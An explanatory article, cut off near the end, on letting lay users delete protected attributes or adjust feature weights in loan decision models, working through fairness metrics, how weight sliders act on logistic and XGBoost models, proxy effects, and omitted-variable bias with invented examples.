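# Letting users reweight the inputs of a decision model: what deleting protected attributes and adjusting proxies does to group fairness

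## What are protected attributes, proxies and feature weights, and how is group fairness measured?

A decision model turns facts about a person into a score, and the score into a decision such as accepting or rejecting a loan application. Specialists normally choose the inputs and how much each one counts. In recent years, researchers have built experimental loan models that let lay users, meaning people without training in AI or lending, remove an input or change how much it counts. The aim is usually fairness, often between groups such as men and women or citizens and foreigners.

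Take an applicant who earns 2,400 euros a month, has spent three years in the current job, rents a flat and holds a foreign passport. A small invented model scores the application on four features (the usual name for a model's inputs):

| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, in thousands of euros | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
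| Owns home (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Foreign national (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Constant | | | −1.2 |
| Sum | | | −0.4 |

This is a logistic model, which converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The result is always between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives 0.5. For this applicant *p* is 0.40, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the model rejects the application.

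Real systems differ mainly in size. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, used the same arithmetic with 26 features and data on 1,000 past loan decisions from a financial services company. Their model accepted every applicant whose probability was above 50 per cent. Each weight appeared on screen as a bar, and 388 online participants could drag the bars to suggest other weights.

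The 0.5 beside income is a feature weight, a number that users see as the feature's importance and may change. In a logistic model, it multiplies the feature's value. In other kinds of model, the numbers called feature weights work quite differently.

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law or a stated policy forbids discrimination. Here it is nationality, and other common ones are sex, race and age. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used open-source toolkit for measuring bias, notes that the list varies with the application. Nationality affects the result in the example. A citizen with the same income, job and rented flat has a sum of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57, and gets the loan.

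A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute, which makes it harder to spot than the attribute itself. Somebody who moved to the country three years ago will rarely have ten years with a local employer, so a short time in the current job is some evidence of nationality. Home ownership may be too. In the design workshops that Nakao and colleagues ran, one participant raised this worry about addresses: "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community".

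Unawareness is the policy of leaving protected attributes out of a model's inputs. It is simple and easy to check, but proxies for those attributes remain in the inputs, so Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismiss it as ineffective on the first page of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

A user who finds the rejection unfair can delete nationality (or sex, in a model that has it), or keep it and change the weight of an ordinary feature (income, housing status or employment length). Deleting nationality removes the −0.7, so if the other weights stay the same, the sum rises to 0.3 and the applicant gets the loan. If the lender retrains the model after the deletion, the other weights will change too, and so may the decision. Raising the income weight from 0.5 to 0.7 instead adds 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 to the sum, which increases the probability to 0.52, enough for the applicant to get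 the loan. Raising it only to 0.6 increases the probability to 0.46, which is still too low.

Neither calculation measures the effect on groups. A higher income weight raises the score of everyone with an income, and raises high earners' scores the most. To find out which group gains on balance, one has to score many people and compare the groups. The difference between them is the group gap, which can mean a difference in average score or in acceptance rate. These two gaps don't always change together, because scores can shift without anyone crossing the cut-off.

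### Three measures of the gap

Suppose the model scores 100 citizens and 100 foreign nationals, and suppose somebody knows which of them would repay. The counts are invented.

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 48 | 28 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would not repay, and accepted | 12 | 12 |
| All accepted | 60 | 40 |

The **demographic parity ratio (DPR)** is the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's. Here it is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, and a value of 1 would mean equal rates. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of unfairness, though the rule's legal standing is much narrower than its popularity suggests. In the original loan data used by Nakao and colleagues, the DPR for nationality was 0.854 (they call the ratio "disparate impact"). Ordinary training, with no intent to disfavour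 foreigners, produced a model with a DPR of 0.718, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

DPR is a coarse summary. Acceptance rates of 4 and 6 per cent give the same DPR, 0.67, as rates of 40 and 60 per cent. With three or more groups, the ratio also doesn't show which two groups are being compared. In a synthetic hiring example from the online course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 23 per cent of men, 15 per cent of women and 11 per cent of non-binary applicants. The DPR of 0.48 is the rate for non-binary applicants divided by the rate for men, and it leaves out the rate for women.

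The **equal opportunity difference (EOD)** is the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of creditworthy people (those who would repay) whom the model accepts. The model accepts 48 of the 60 creditworthy citizens (0.80) and 28 of the 40 creditworthy foreign nationals (0.70), so the EOD is 0.10. The idea comes from Hardt and colleagues, who explained it in terms of loans by saying that people who pay back their loans should have had the same chance of getting them.

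The **average odds difference (AOD)** is the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people the model accepts among those who would not repay. It is 12 / 40 = 0.30 for citizens and 12 / 60 = 0.20 for foreign nationals, a gap of 0.10. The gap in true positive rates is also 0.10, so AOD is 0.10. A value of zero again means no gap.

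The abbreviations are easy to confuse. The code in *Group Fairness Metrics* uses "eod" for the equalised odds difference, a separate measure that is the larger of the two gaps, whereas AOD is their average. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines this measure in the same way.

The data each measure needs matters more. DPR needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. EOD and AOD also depend on who would repay, which a lender never observes for the people it rejected, so data sets contain a substitute. In the data that Nakao and colleagues used, the recorded outcome was the company's own past decision to accept or reject. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) used the public Home Credit data set, which records whether a client had difficulty paying. Payment difficulty is closer to creditworthiness than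 a past decision is. When the recorded outcome is a past decision, a model can get a good EOD by copying any bias the loan officers had.

All three measures also require data on the protected attribute. A lender who deletes nationality from the model's inputs still has to record it elsewhere to check how the deletion affected group fairness.

### One change, different verdicts

If a user deletes nationality from the model and leaves the other weights unchanged, no citizen's score changes, because the deleted term was zero for citizens. Every foreign national's sum rises by 0.7. Suppose this takes 20 more foreign nationals over the cut-off, 2 who would repay and 18 who would not. The split is deliberately lopsided to make the conflict clear. The model now accepts 30 of the 40 foreign nationals who would repay and 30 of the 60 who would not. The last column of the table below shows a flawless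 model, which accepts exactly the people who would repay.

| Measure | Before | After the deletion | Flawless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (1 is equal) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| EOD (0 is equal) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| AOD (0 is equal) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |

Measured by DPR, the deletion succeeds completely, and it also halves the EOD. But the AOD gets worse, because the false positive rate among foreign nationals rises from 0.20 to 0.50, compared with 0.30 for citizens. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this reason, since equal acceptance rates can result from choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

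Whether AOD improves also depends on the formula. The table averages the absolute sizes of the two gaps. The AIF360 toolkit's "average odds difference" function keeps their signs, subtracting the privileged group's rate from the other group's. With that formula, AOD goes from −0.10 to +0.075, which is an improvement because it is closer to zero. A shortfall of 0.05 in one rate has partly cancelled an excess of 0.20 in the other. AIF360 offers the absolute version separately as "average odds error", and a developer commenting on GitHub gave the cancelling as one reason to find the name "average odds difference" confusing. Published AOD figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

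The flawless model has no gap by EOD or AOD, but its DPR is still below 0.8, because 60 citizens would repay and only 40 foreign nationals. A perfect predictor has unequal acceptance rates whenever the groups repay at different rates. An imperfect model can have the same problem. Suppose it accepts a share *t* of those who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not, with the same *t* and *f* in both groups, so that the AOD is zero. It then accepts 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the citizens and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of the foreign nationals. These rates are equal only if *t* = *f*, and a model that accepts good and bad risks at the same rate is useless for lending. A useful model can have a DPR of 1 and an EOD of 0 together, but in this population it must accept a larger share of the bad risks in one group than in the other.

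Such conflicts also occur outside invented examples. Taka and colleagues asked 58 lay users which decisions of a loan model were fair, flipped the outcomes that users had marked unfair, and retrained the model with these cases added. For marital status, the DPR improved from 0.65 to 0.66 and the EOD improved from 0.23 to 0.21, but the AOD worsened from 0.27 to 0.28. These changes are perhaps too small to matter to any applicant, but someone who looked at only one of the three metrics could have concluded that retraining made the model either fairer or less fair, depending on the metric.

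Which measure should take priority depends on one's beliefs about the data and the harm. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity where the data are known to contain bias, and equal opportunity where the historical data are useful and wrongly rejecting an applicant is much worse than wrongly accepting one. That difference in harm is doubtful in lending, because a loan that the borrower cannot repay hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

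### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

DPR, EOD and AOD all measure outcome fairness, which concerns who gets accepted. Deleting an input aims at procedural fairness, which concerns how the model reaches its decisions. For a user who can delete inputs, this means which inputs the model uses. A person may believe that nationality has no place in a credit decision, whatever the acceptance rates are.

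Researchers have tried to measure this too. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked people which features were fair to use and selected features accordingly. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that judging only the inputs ignores how the model uses them. They instead pair each person with the most similar person in the other group, calculate how much every feature contributed to each one's result, and test whether the two sets of contributions differ. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji had earlier found that the machine-learning literature of the time used the term "procedural fairness" too narrowly. They argued that procedural justice in law covers the governing rules and the whole system around an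 algorithm, of which the list of inputs is a small part.

In experiments on one synthetic and six real data sets, Wang and colleagues found that a model with a fair procedure still gives unequal outcomes if its training data are biased. They also found that a model whose procedure favours the disadvantaged group can offset that bias and reach equal acceptance rates. Because bias in the data and unfairness in the procedure can add up or cancel out, an acceptance rate alone is poor evidence of how a model decides.

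The three measures cannot supply that evidence because they depend only on the decision, the true outcome and the group, not on the features. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this type "oblivious". Two lenders with the same table of counts get the same DPR, EOD and AOD, even if only one of their models uses nationality. Someone who objects to the use of nationality in principle can therefore accept every number above and still object. But the case for deletion often includes a prediction that foreign applicants will fare better once the model no longer has their nationality, and acceptance rates can show whether they do.

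## What does changing a weight do inside the model?

Developers can connect a slider labelled "income" to a model in several ways, and the label doesn't reveal which one they chose. The software may write the new number straight into the scoring formula, or it may multiply every applicant's income by that number and train the model again. It may also pass the number to a setting that affects how the training algorithm picks features. The same movement of the slider then has very different results:

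| What the software does with the new weight | Weight doubled | Weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the coefficient in a linear or logistic model, without retraining | The feature contributes twice as much | The feature contributes nothing, and the other weights stay the same |
| Rescales the input and retrains a linear or logistic model | No change | The feature is gone, and the other weights adjust |
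| Does the same with a penalty on large coefficients (regularisation) | A limited change | The feature is gone, and the other weights adjust |
| Rescales the input and retrains a decision tree | No change | The feature is gone, and the tree adjusts |
| Changes XGBoost's `feature_weights`, with random drawing of features (column sampling) | The feature is available more often | The feature is gone, and the trees adjust |
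| Changes `feature_weights` without column sampling | No change | No change |

### Overwriting a coefficient

A feature's weight in a linear or logistic model is also called its coefficient. If the software overwrites a coefficient and rescores the applicants without retraining, each applicant's weighted sum changes by the change in the coefficient times that applicant's value for the feature. Nakao and colleagues tested their users' suggestions this way. This is the only method in the table whose result a user can work out on paper.

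How much an input adds to the score depends on the applicant's value as well as the weight. In the example above, home ownership has a weight of 0.6 and years in the current job only 0.1. But the applicant rents, so home ownership adds nothing to the score, while the three years in the job add 0.3. Raising the weight of home ownership wouldn't help this applicant. The interface that Nakao and colleagues built therefore showed the weight as the length of a bar, and the weight times the value, which they call "criticality", as the strength of the bar's colour.

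The result also depends on how the developer coded the feature. Suppose the average income is 3,000 euros and the model stores each income as its difference from that average, so the applicant's 2.4 becomes −0.6. Changing the constant from −1.2 to 0.3 compensates for this, so every applicant's score stays the same. But raising the income weight from 0.5 to 0.7 now lowers this applicant's sum from −0.4 to −0.52, and the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.37. With the original coding, the same change raised the probability to 0.52 and got the applicant the loan.

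Changing one weight by hand also leaves the others at values fitted to the old one. Training sets all the weights and the constant together, so that the average predicted probability matches the share of good outcomes in the training data. With the original coding, raising the income weight to 0.7 adds 0.6 to the sum for someone with an average income. The lender then accepts more people and takes on more risk, which the user may not have intended. Keeping the number of loans steady would require lowering the constant or raising the cut-off, which an income slider doesn't do.

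### Rescaling an input and retraining

A developer who wants the other weights to adjust may multiply the feature by a factor and retrain the model. In an ordinary linear or logistic model, this has no effect. If every income in the data doubles, training halves the income coefficient, so income contributes the same amount to the score as before.

Regularisation changes this somewhat. It adds a penalty for large coefficients, to stop the model from fitting accidents in the training data. In a linear model with a single feature *x* and an outcome *y*, both measured from their averages, training with the common "L2" penalty minimises

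Σ(*y* − *bx*)² + λ*b*²

where *b* is the coefficient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is *b* = *S*xy / (*S*xx + λ), where *S*xy is the sum of *x* times *y* over all applicants and *S*xx is the sum of *x* squared. If the developer multiplies *x* by a factor *k* and retrains, the effect of one original unit of *x* becomes

*S*xy / (*S*xx + λ/*k*²)

Doubling the input therefore has the same effect as cutting the penalty on that feature to a quarter. The table below uses invented sums, with *S*xx = 100, *S*xy = 50 and λ = 25. The last column uses a hundred times as much data and the same penalty.

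| Factor applied to the input | Effect without penalty | Effect with penalty | With penalty and 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

A factor below 1 shrinks the effect further, and a factor above 1 undoes some of the shrinkage. No factor can push the effect above 0.50, its estimated value without the penalty, and in a large data set moving the slider changes almost nothing. When several features are correlated, the rescaled one can also take over some of the others' effect, because using it to represent what they have in common now adds least to the penalty. Many developers also standardise each column just before training by dividing it by its own spread, which cancels the factor completely.

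A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 2.4. After the doubling, the question becomes whether income is above 4.8, and the same applicants answer yes. Each applicant ends up in the same final group (a "leaf") as before, with the same score.

Zero is the exception for all these models, because multiplying a feature by zero gives everyone the same value and the retrained model can't use it. A user could therefore find that the bottom of the slider deletes a feature while every other position does little or nothing. Nakao and colleagues based their interface on design principles, one of which requires the system to honour user feedback. Rescaling a feature and then retraining can break that principle without any error message.

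### What XGBoost's feature weights control

XGBoost is a widely used open-source library that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. An applicant's score is the sum of the results from all the trees, so it has no coefficient for income that a user could overwrite. (The library also has a linear mode, which does have coefficients, but version 3.3.0 deprecated it.)

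XGBoost does have a setting named `feature_weights`, which its documentation defines as "the probability of each feature being selected when using column sampling". Column sampling restricts the algorithm to a random selection of the features, drawn anew for each tree, level of a tree or split. Three settings control the fractions sampled at these stages, and the fractions multiply. With 64 features and all three fractions at 0.5, only 8 features are available at each split. All three default to 1, so every feature is always available and the weights have no effect.

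Suppose a model has three features with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance that each is available at a given split depends on how many the algorithm draws:

| Features drawn | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three | 92% | 78% | 29% |
| All three (the default) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A feature's weight affects how often it is drawn, but the algorithm then picks whichever drawn feature gives the best split. A highly predictive feature with a low weight can therefore still have a large effect. If it is missing from one tree, a later tree can use it, or a correlated feature can take its place. The weight also doesn't set the direction of a feature's effect. For example, raising the weight of income makes income available more often, but the training data still determine whether a higher income raises the score.

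XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* gives ten features weights from 0 to 9 and draws a fifth of them at each split. The code checks that the trees never use the feature with weight 0 and use the one with weight 9 most often. But the features and the outcome are all random numbers, so no feature predicts the outcome better than another, and the weights almost entirely determine which ones the trees use. In loan data, some features predict repayment much better than others, so the weights would have less influence.

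This has confused programmers too. In *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a thread on XGBoost's user forum, somebody gave one of three features a weight of zero and was surprised to find it still in the trees. The reply explained that the weights apply only when column sampling is on. It's unclear from the thread whether that was the cause, but according to the documentation, the weights have no effect under the default settings. A user could therefore set the weight of sex to zero, see a zero on the screen, and get a retrained model that uses sex exactly as before.

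Taka, Nakao and colleagues used this setting to build some of their users' weights into a loan model in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (2023). If column sampling was at its default, those weights had no effect, and any difference from the model retrained on fairness labels alone came from something else, possibly the data. The version with weights used only the cases for which a participant had given both a label and weights.

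The sliders in their interface probably also displayed one quantity and changed another. The weights on screen differed between features from the start, and the weight of total income was zero. `feature_weights` defaults to the same value for every feature, so the displayed numbers were presumably importance scores, which software calculates after training.

Importance scores themselves come in several kinds. eli5, a library for explaining models, offers three for XGBoost:

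- "gain", the average improvement when a tree splits on the feature
- "weight", the number of times the trees split on it
- "cover", the average coverage of the feature when the trees use it, which is roughly how many training cases those splits affect

These three measures can rank features differently. Income has many split points, so trees may split on it often for small improvements, but a tree can split on a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership only once along any path. None of the measures shows whether a feature helps or harms a particular applicant.

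### Normalisation

Interfaces often display weights as shares that add up to 1. When a participant in the study by Taka and colleagues changed one weight, the total was no longer 1, so the researchers rescaled all the weights after each piece of feedback. Suppose a user doubles the share of income from 0.4 to 0.8:

| Feature | Before | User's setting | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
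| Years in current job | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Housing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Nationality | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The user doubled the weight on income, but income's share rose by only 43 per cent. The other three features each lost 29 per cent of their share, although the user hadn't changed their weights. To give income an actual share of 0.8, the user would have to enter 2.4, which isn't possible on a slider that stops at 1. Doubling all four weights leaves their shares unchanged.

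XGBoost divides the weights by their total anyway, so only their proportions matter. In a logistic model, their absolute size also matters because of the constant. In the earlier example, the citizen's contributions total 1.5 and the constant is −1.2, so the sum is 0.3 and the model accepts the citizen. If a normalising step halves all the coefficients but not the constant, the sum becomes 0.75 − 1.2 = −0.45, and the model rejects the same person. Halving the constant too would give a sum of 0.15 and preserve the acceptance. Every decision at the 0.5 cut-off would then stay the same, although the probabilities would all be closer to 0.5.

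### One set of weights for everyone, or one for each application

A changed weight can apply to every applicant or only to the application the user is viewing. Taka and colleagues trained a global model on all participants' feedback and a separate model for each participant. Each model scores all applicants by the same rule. Nakao and colleagues let users change the weights for individual applications. They averaged the suggestions for each application, applied the averages to that application only, and kept the original weights where nobody had suggested a change.

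Under that procedure, two people with the same facts can get different decisions. Suppose a second applicant is identical to the one in the example. A user who thinks income should count for more opens only the first application and raises income's weight to 0.7. The model then approves the first application but still rejects the second.

Changing weights for one application is close to overruling the decision, because a large enough change to the weight of any nonzero feature can reverse it. For this applicant, an income weight just above 0.67 is enough. Overruling a model can be justified, for example when someone has been in their job only briefly because their previous employer went bankrupt. But if that is a good reason for one person, it is a good reason for everyone in the same position, and changing the weights for one application doesn't help the others, including future applicants.

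Fairness measurements also become harder to interpret, because a group gap calculated from such a mixture depends partly on which applications users opened. If they mostly opened rejected applications from foreign nationals, the gap could shrink even though the rule for future applicants hadn't changed.

### Small weights with large influence

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a small weight, but users who want to remove an unfair influence will probably look for a large one. The simplest reason for a misleadingly small weight is the feature's unit of measurement. If the example model recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight would be 0.0005 instead of 0.5. It would look negligible beside the 0.6 for home ownership, but income would still contribute 1.2 to the applicant's score.

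Correlated features are a more serious problem because one effect can be split across their coefficients. Suppose a model contains two columns that always have the same value, such as a nationality field and a copy of it under another name. Only the sum of their coefficients affects the score, so −0.7 and 0, −0.35 and −0.35, or even −1.0 and 0.3 all produce the same decisions. The L2 penalty favours the even split, because 0.35² + 0.35² is half of 0.7². With ten such columns, each would get a coefficient of −0.07, smaller in magnitude than the 0.1 for a year in the job. A user looking at the bars would see ten features that look trivial, though together they still lower every foreign national's score by 0.7. Real proxies are rarely exact copies, so the effect is split less evenly.

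In these cases the display is accurate and the user misreads it. Developers can also make the display misleading on purpose. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took neural networks that used a protected attribute and trained them further, so that the attribute appeared unimportant. They used four public data sets, on census incomes, German credit, bank marketing and criminal risk. The networks had up to nine hidden layers. During the extra training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual error *L*:

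*L*′ = *L* + (α/*n*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ⱼ|

Here *x*ⱼ is the protected attribute, the sum runs over the *n* people in the training data, and α (set to 3) is the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how sensitive the error is to a very small change in the recorded attribute. Training with this penalty pushes that sensitivity towards zero for each person.

The researchers then applied six popular methods for calculating feature importance. The table below shows gender's rank in the census data under four of them, averaged over ten training runs. A higher rank number means less importance.

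| Explanation method | Average rank of gender, before | After | People with gender in their top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |

Gender had become one of the least important features by every method, and this also held for people who weren't in the training data. On this test data, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the data set and the attribute. Dimanov and colleagues describe this as little change, which is reasonable for the census and bank data. But between 7 and 19 per cent of individual predictions changed, including 16 to 18 per cent in the German credit data, which a lender would notice.

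Dimanov and colleagues found that the modified networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained with the attribute held constant, so the modified networks were still using it. The explanation methods probably missed this because gender takes only two values, such as 0 and 1. A function can be flat at both values and still jump somewhere in between. Methods based on slopes don't detect the jump, although men and women get different scores. This explains the results for gradients, integrated gradients and the version of SHAP in the study, which also relied on gradients. It explains the results less well for LIME, which alters the inputs and fits a simple model to the results.

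Across the ten combinations of data set and attribute, group fairness fell in some of the modified networks, rose in others and hardly changed in the rest. A fall in displayed importance was therefore no evidence that the gap between groups had widened or narrowed.

The experiment used deliberately altered networks, so it shows that such concealment is possible but not how often it happens. The same trick doesn't work on a logistic model that displays its real coefficients, because those coefficients are the model. The danger is greater when a separate method produces the displayed weights. Later research found that different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and that simple models that imitate a complex one can be less accurate imitations for some groups than for others. A minority applicant might then see weights that describe decisions about majority applicants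 better than the decision about their own application.

A more direct test is to change the recorded nationality on each application, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions change. This would catch a jump between 0 and 1 that a slope misses. But it measures only the influence of the nationality field itself, so it misses any influence that passes through years in the job or home ownership.

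## What happens to group outcomes when a protected attribute is deleted?

When a lender deletes a protected attribute and retrains the model, the attribute no longer contributes directly to the score, but the remaining features get new weights that take over part of its influence. Who gains depends mainly on the sign of the deleted weight. Deletion tends to help a group whose scores the attribute lowered and hurt a group whose scores it raised. People who delete sex or nationality are usually thinking of a group whose scores were lowered, but loan data contain both kinds of group.

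### How the other weights change

Suppose the outcome *Y* that a lender wants to predict, such as how much of a loan comes back, follows this equation:

*Y* = *b*X *X* + *b*A *A* + *e*

Here *X* is employment length, and *A* is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 0. The last term, *e*, stands for everything else and has no correlation with *X* or *A*. A linear regression on enough data finds the weights *b*X and *b*A. (It also finds a constant, which doesn't affect the gap between the groups.)

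Without *A*, the regression gives *X* the weight Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*). The variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Putting the equation for *Y* into the covariance gives

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = *b*X Var(*X*) + *b*A Cov(*X*, *A*)

and dividing by Var(*X*) gives

new weight of *X* = *b*X + *b*A Cov(*X*, *A*) / Var(*X*)

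Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the attribute had no weight before it was deleted or if employment length is uncorrelated with group membership.

Suppose two groups are the same size. Employment length, *X*, averages 5 units in group 0 and 4 units in group 1 (a unit might be two years), with a variance of 1 within each group, and *b*X is 1. The covariance of *X* and *A* is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. The difference between the group averages adds 0.25 to the variance of *X*, making it 1.25 across both groups, so the ratio of the covariance to the variance is −0.2.

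The table shows what deletion does when group membership carries a penalty (*b*A = −1) or a bonus (*b*A = +1). The score gap is group 1's average score minus group 0's. The acceptance rates assume that employment length follows a bell curve in each group and that the lender always accepts the best-scoring half of all applicants.

| | Penalty for group 1 (*b*A = −1) | Bonus for group 1 (*b*A = +1) |
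|---|---|---|
| Weight of employment, with *A* | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of employment, *A* deleted | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Score gap, with *A* | −2 | 0 |
| Score gap, *A* deleted | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Acceptance, groups 0 and 1, with *A* | 84% and 16% | 50% and 50% |
| Acceptance, groups 0 and 1, *A* deleted | 69% and 31% | 69% and 31% |
| DPR, with *A* | 0.19 | 1 |
| DPR, *A* deleted | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the penalty, group 1 originally lost one point for shorter employment and another for membership. Deletion removes the membership penalty, but the higher weight on employment takes away another 0.2 points, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. With the bonus, membership originally offset the point lost for shorter employment exactly. Deletion removes the bonus, and the lower weight on employment restores only 0.2 points, which leaves group 1 behind by 0.8.

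The acceptance rates after deletion are the same in both columns because employment length is the only feature left. The lender can only accept the people with the longest employment, whether group 1 repays worse or better than its employment length predicts.

In general, deletion changes the score gap by −*b*A(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the squared correlation between employment length and group membership (0.2 in this example). The formula also holds for a linear model with many features if *R*² is the share of the variation in *A* that a linear regression on all the other features explains. Strong proxies therefore weaken the effect of deletion. They preserve most of a penalty, which is the usual complaint about them, but they also preserve most of a bonus.

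The sign of *b*A determines which group gains from the deletion, but not whether the gap shrinks. If the bonus were 3 points, group 1 would lead by 2 points before the deletion and trail by 0.4 after it. The gap would be much smaller, although group 1 would have lost 2.4 points relative to group 0.

The meaning of *b*A's sign depends on the recorded outcome. If the outcome is a past human decision, a negative *b*A can reflect prejudice and a positive one favouritism. For example, if loan officers marked foreigners down, *b*A will be negative for foreigners, and deleting the attribute removes part of the officers' bias. But if the outcome is repayment, *b*A measures whatever the listed features fail to capture about the group, and its sign is hard to guess in advance.

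The formula is exact for linear regression, approximate for logistic models and inapplicable to XGBoost's trees, but the logic behind it applies more broadly. Without the attribute, an accurate model predicts the average outcome among people who share the same facts, and that average depends on how many of them belong to each group.

### Gains and losses within a group

The retrained model behaves as if it included an estimate of each applicant's group. In the example, the score after deletion is identical to one that replaces *A* with 0.5 − 0.2(*X* − 4.5), a rough probability of belonging to group 1. This probability falls from 0.8 at 3 units of employment to 0.2 at 6 units.

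With a penalty of 1 point, the scores of individual applicants change as follows:

| Employment length | Group 0, with *A* | Group 1, with *A* | Everyone, *A* deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Deleting the protected attribute lowers the score of a group 0 member with 3 units of employment by 0.8 points, because that person resembles group 1. A group 1 member with the same employment gains only 0.2 points, while one with 5 units gains 0.6. A group 1 member with 1 unit loses points, because the higher weight on employment lowers their score by more than the penalty did. Deletion therefore does the least for members of the disadvantaged group who look most typical of it, and it leaves a few of them worse off.

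### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

A lender can ignore group membership without letting employment length stand in for it. The lender first trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that the weight on employment length does not also reflect group membership. When scoring applicants, the lender uses the attribute's population average instead of each applicant's own value. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* and demonstrated it on data from a US programme that uses statistical profiles to direct unemployed people to job-search services.

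In the example, the average of *A* is 0.5, so everyone's score includes the same amount, 0.5 × *b*A. Employment length keeps its weight of 1. With the penalty, an applicant with 3 units of employment would score 3 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The averaged score is 2.5, compared with 2.2 after simple deletion. The lender needs data on the attribute for training but doesn't have to ask new applicants about it.

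| Method | Score gap with penalty | Score gap with bonus | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use *A* | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete *A* and retrain | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.20 |
| Train with *A*, then average it out | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |

Averaging removes the whole proxy effect, leaving a gap of −1 in both cases, equal to the difference in employment length. With the penalty, this brings the groups closer together than deletion does. With the bonus, it produces the largest gap of the three methods, because the proxy had been returning part of the bonus. Removing a proxy effect therefore doesn't always shrink the gap between groups. Someone who believes that employment should count for exactly what it predicts by itself will prefer averaging, but neither averaging nor deletion will satisfy someone who wants equal acceptance rates, especially if employers' discrimination caused the difference in employment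 length.

Averaging also predicts slightly worse than deletion, because a regression without *A* uses all the information in employment length, including what it indicates about group membership. Pope and Sydnor claim better accuracy for averaging only over a stricter policy that also drops the contentious features. Dropping employment length here would add a squared error of 2 with the penalty or 1 with the bonus, compared with 0.25 for averaging.

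When a lender makes a yes-or-no decision using one feature, such as employment length, deletion and averaging accept the same people if the lender accepts the same number under each, because both rank applicants by that feature. The methods produce different results when the score sets a price or combines several features whose relative weights matter. Averaging is unreliable if a feature is nearly a copy of the protected attribute, because the weight it preserves then depends on how training happened to split the effect between the two.

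Actuaries use the same construction. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues calculate the expected claims cost of a customer profile separately for each protected group, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. A price from a model without the attribute implicitly weights each group by its share among customers with that profile, so the profile acts as a proxy for the group. Prince and Schwarcz's *Iowa Law Review* article on proxy discrimination includes a similar proposal, to require statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

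### Both signs in one set of loans

The clearest recent test found both a penalty and a bonus. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform issued in 2019. They trained two XGBoost models to predict default with every feature the platform used to estimate risk, a "blind" one without race and gender and an "aware" one with them.

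The blind model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Its predictions were close to actual default rates for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and for men. When the formula's score measures creditworthiness, *b*A is negative for Black borrowers and positive for women, so deletion should help Black borrowers and hurt women.

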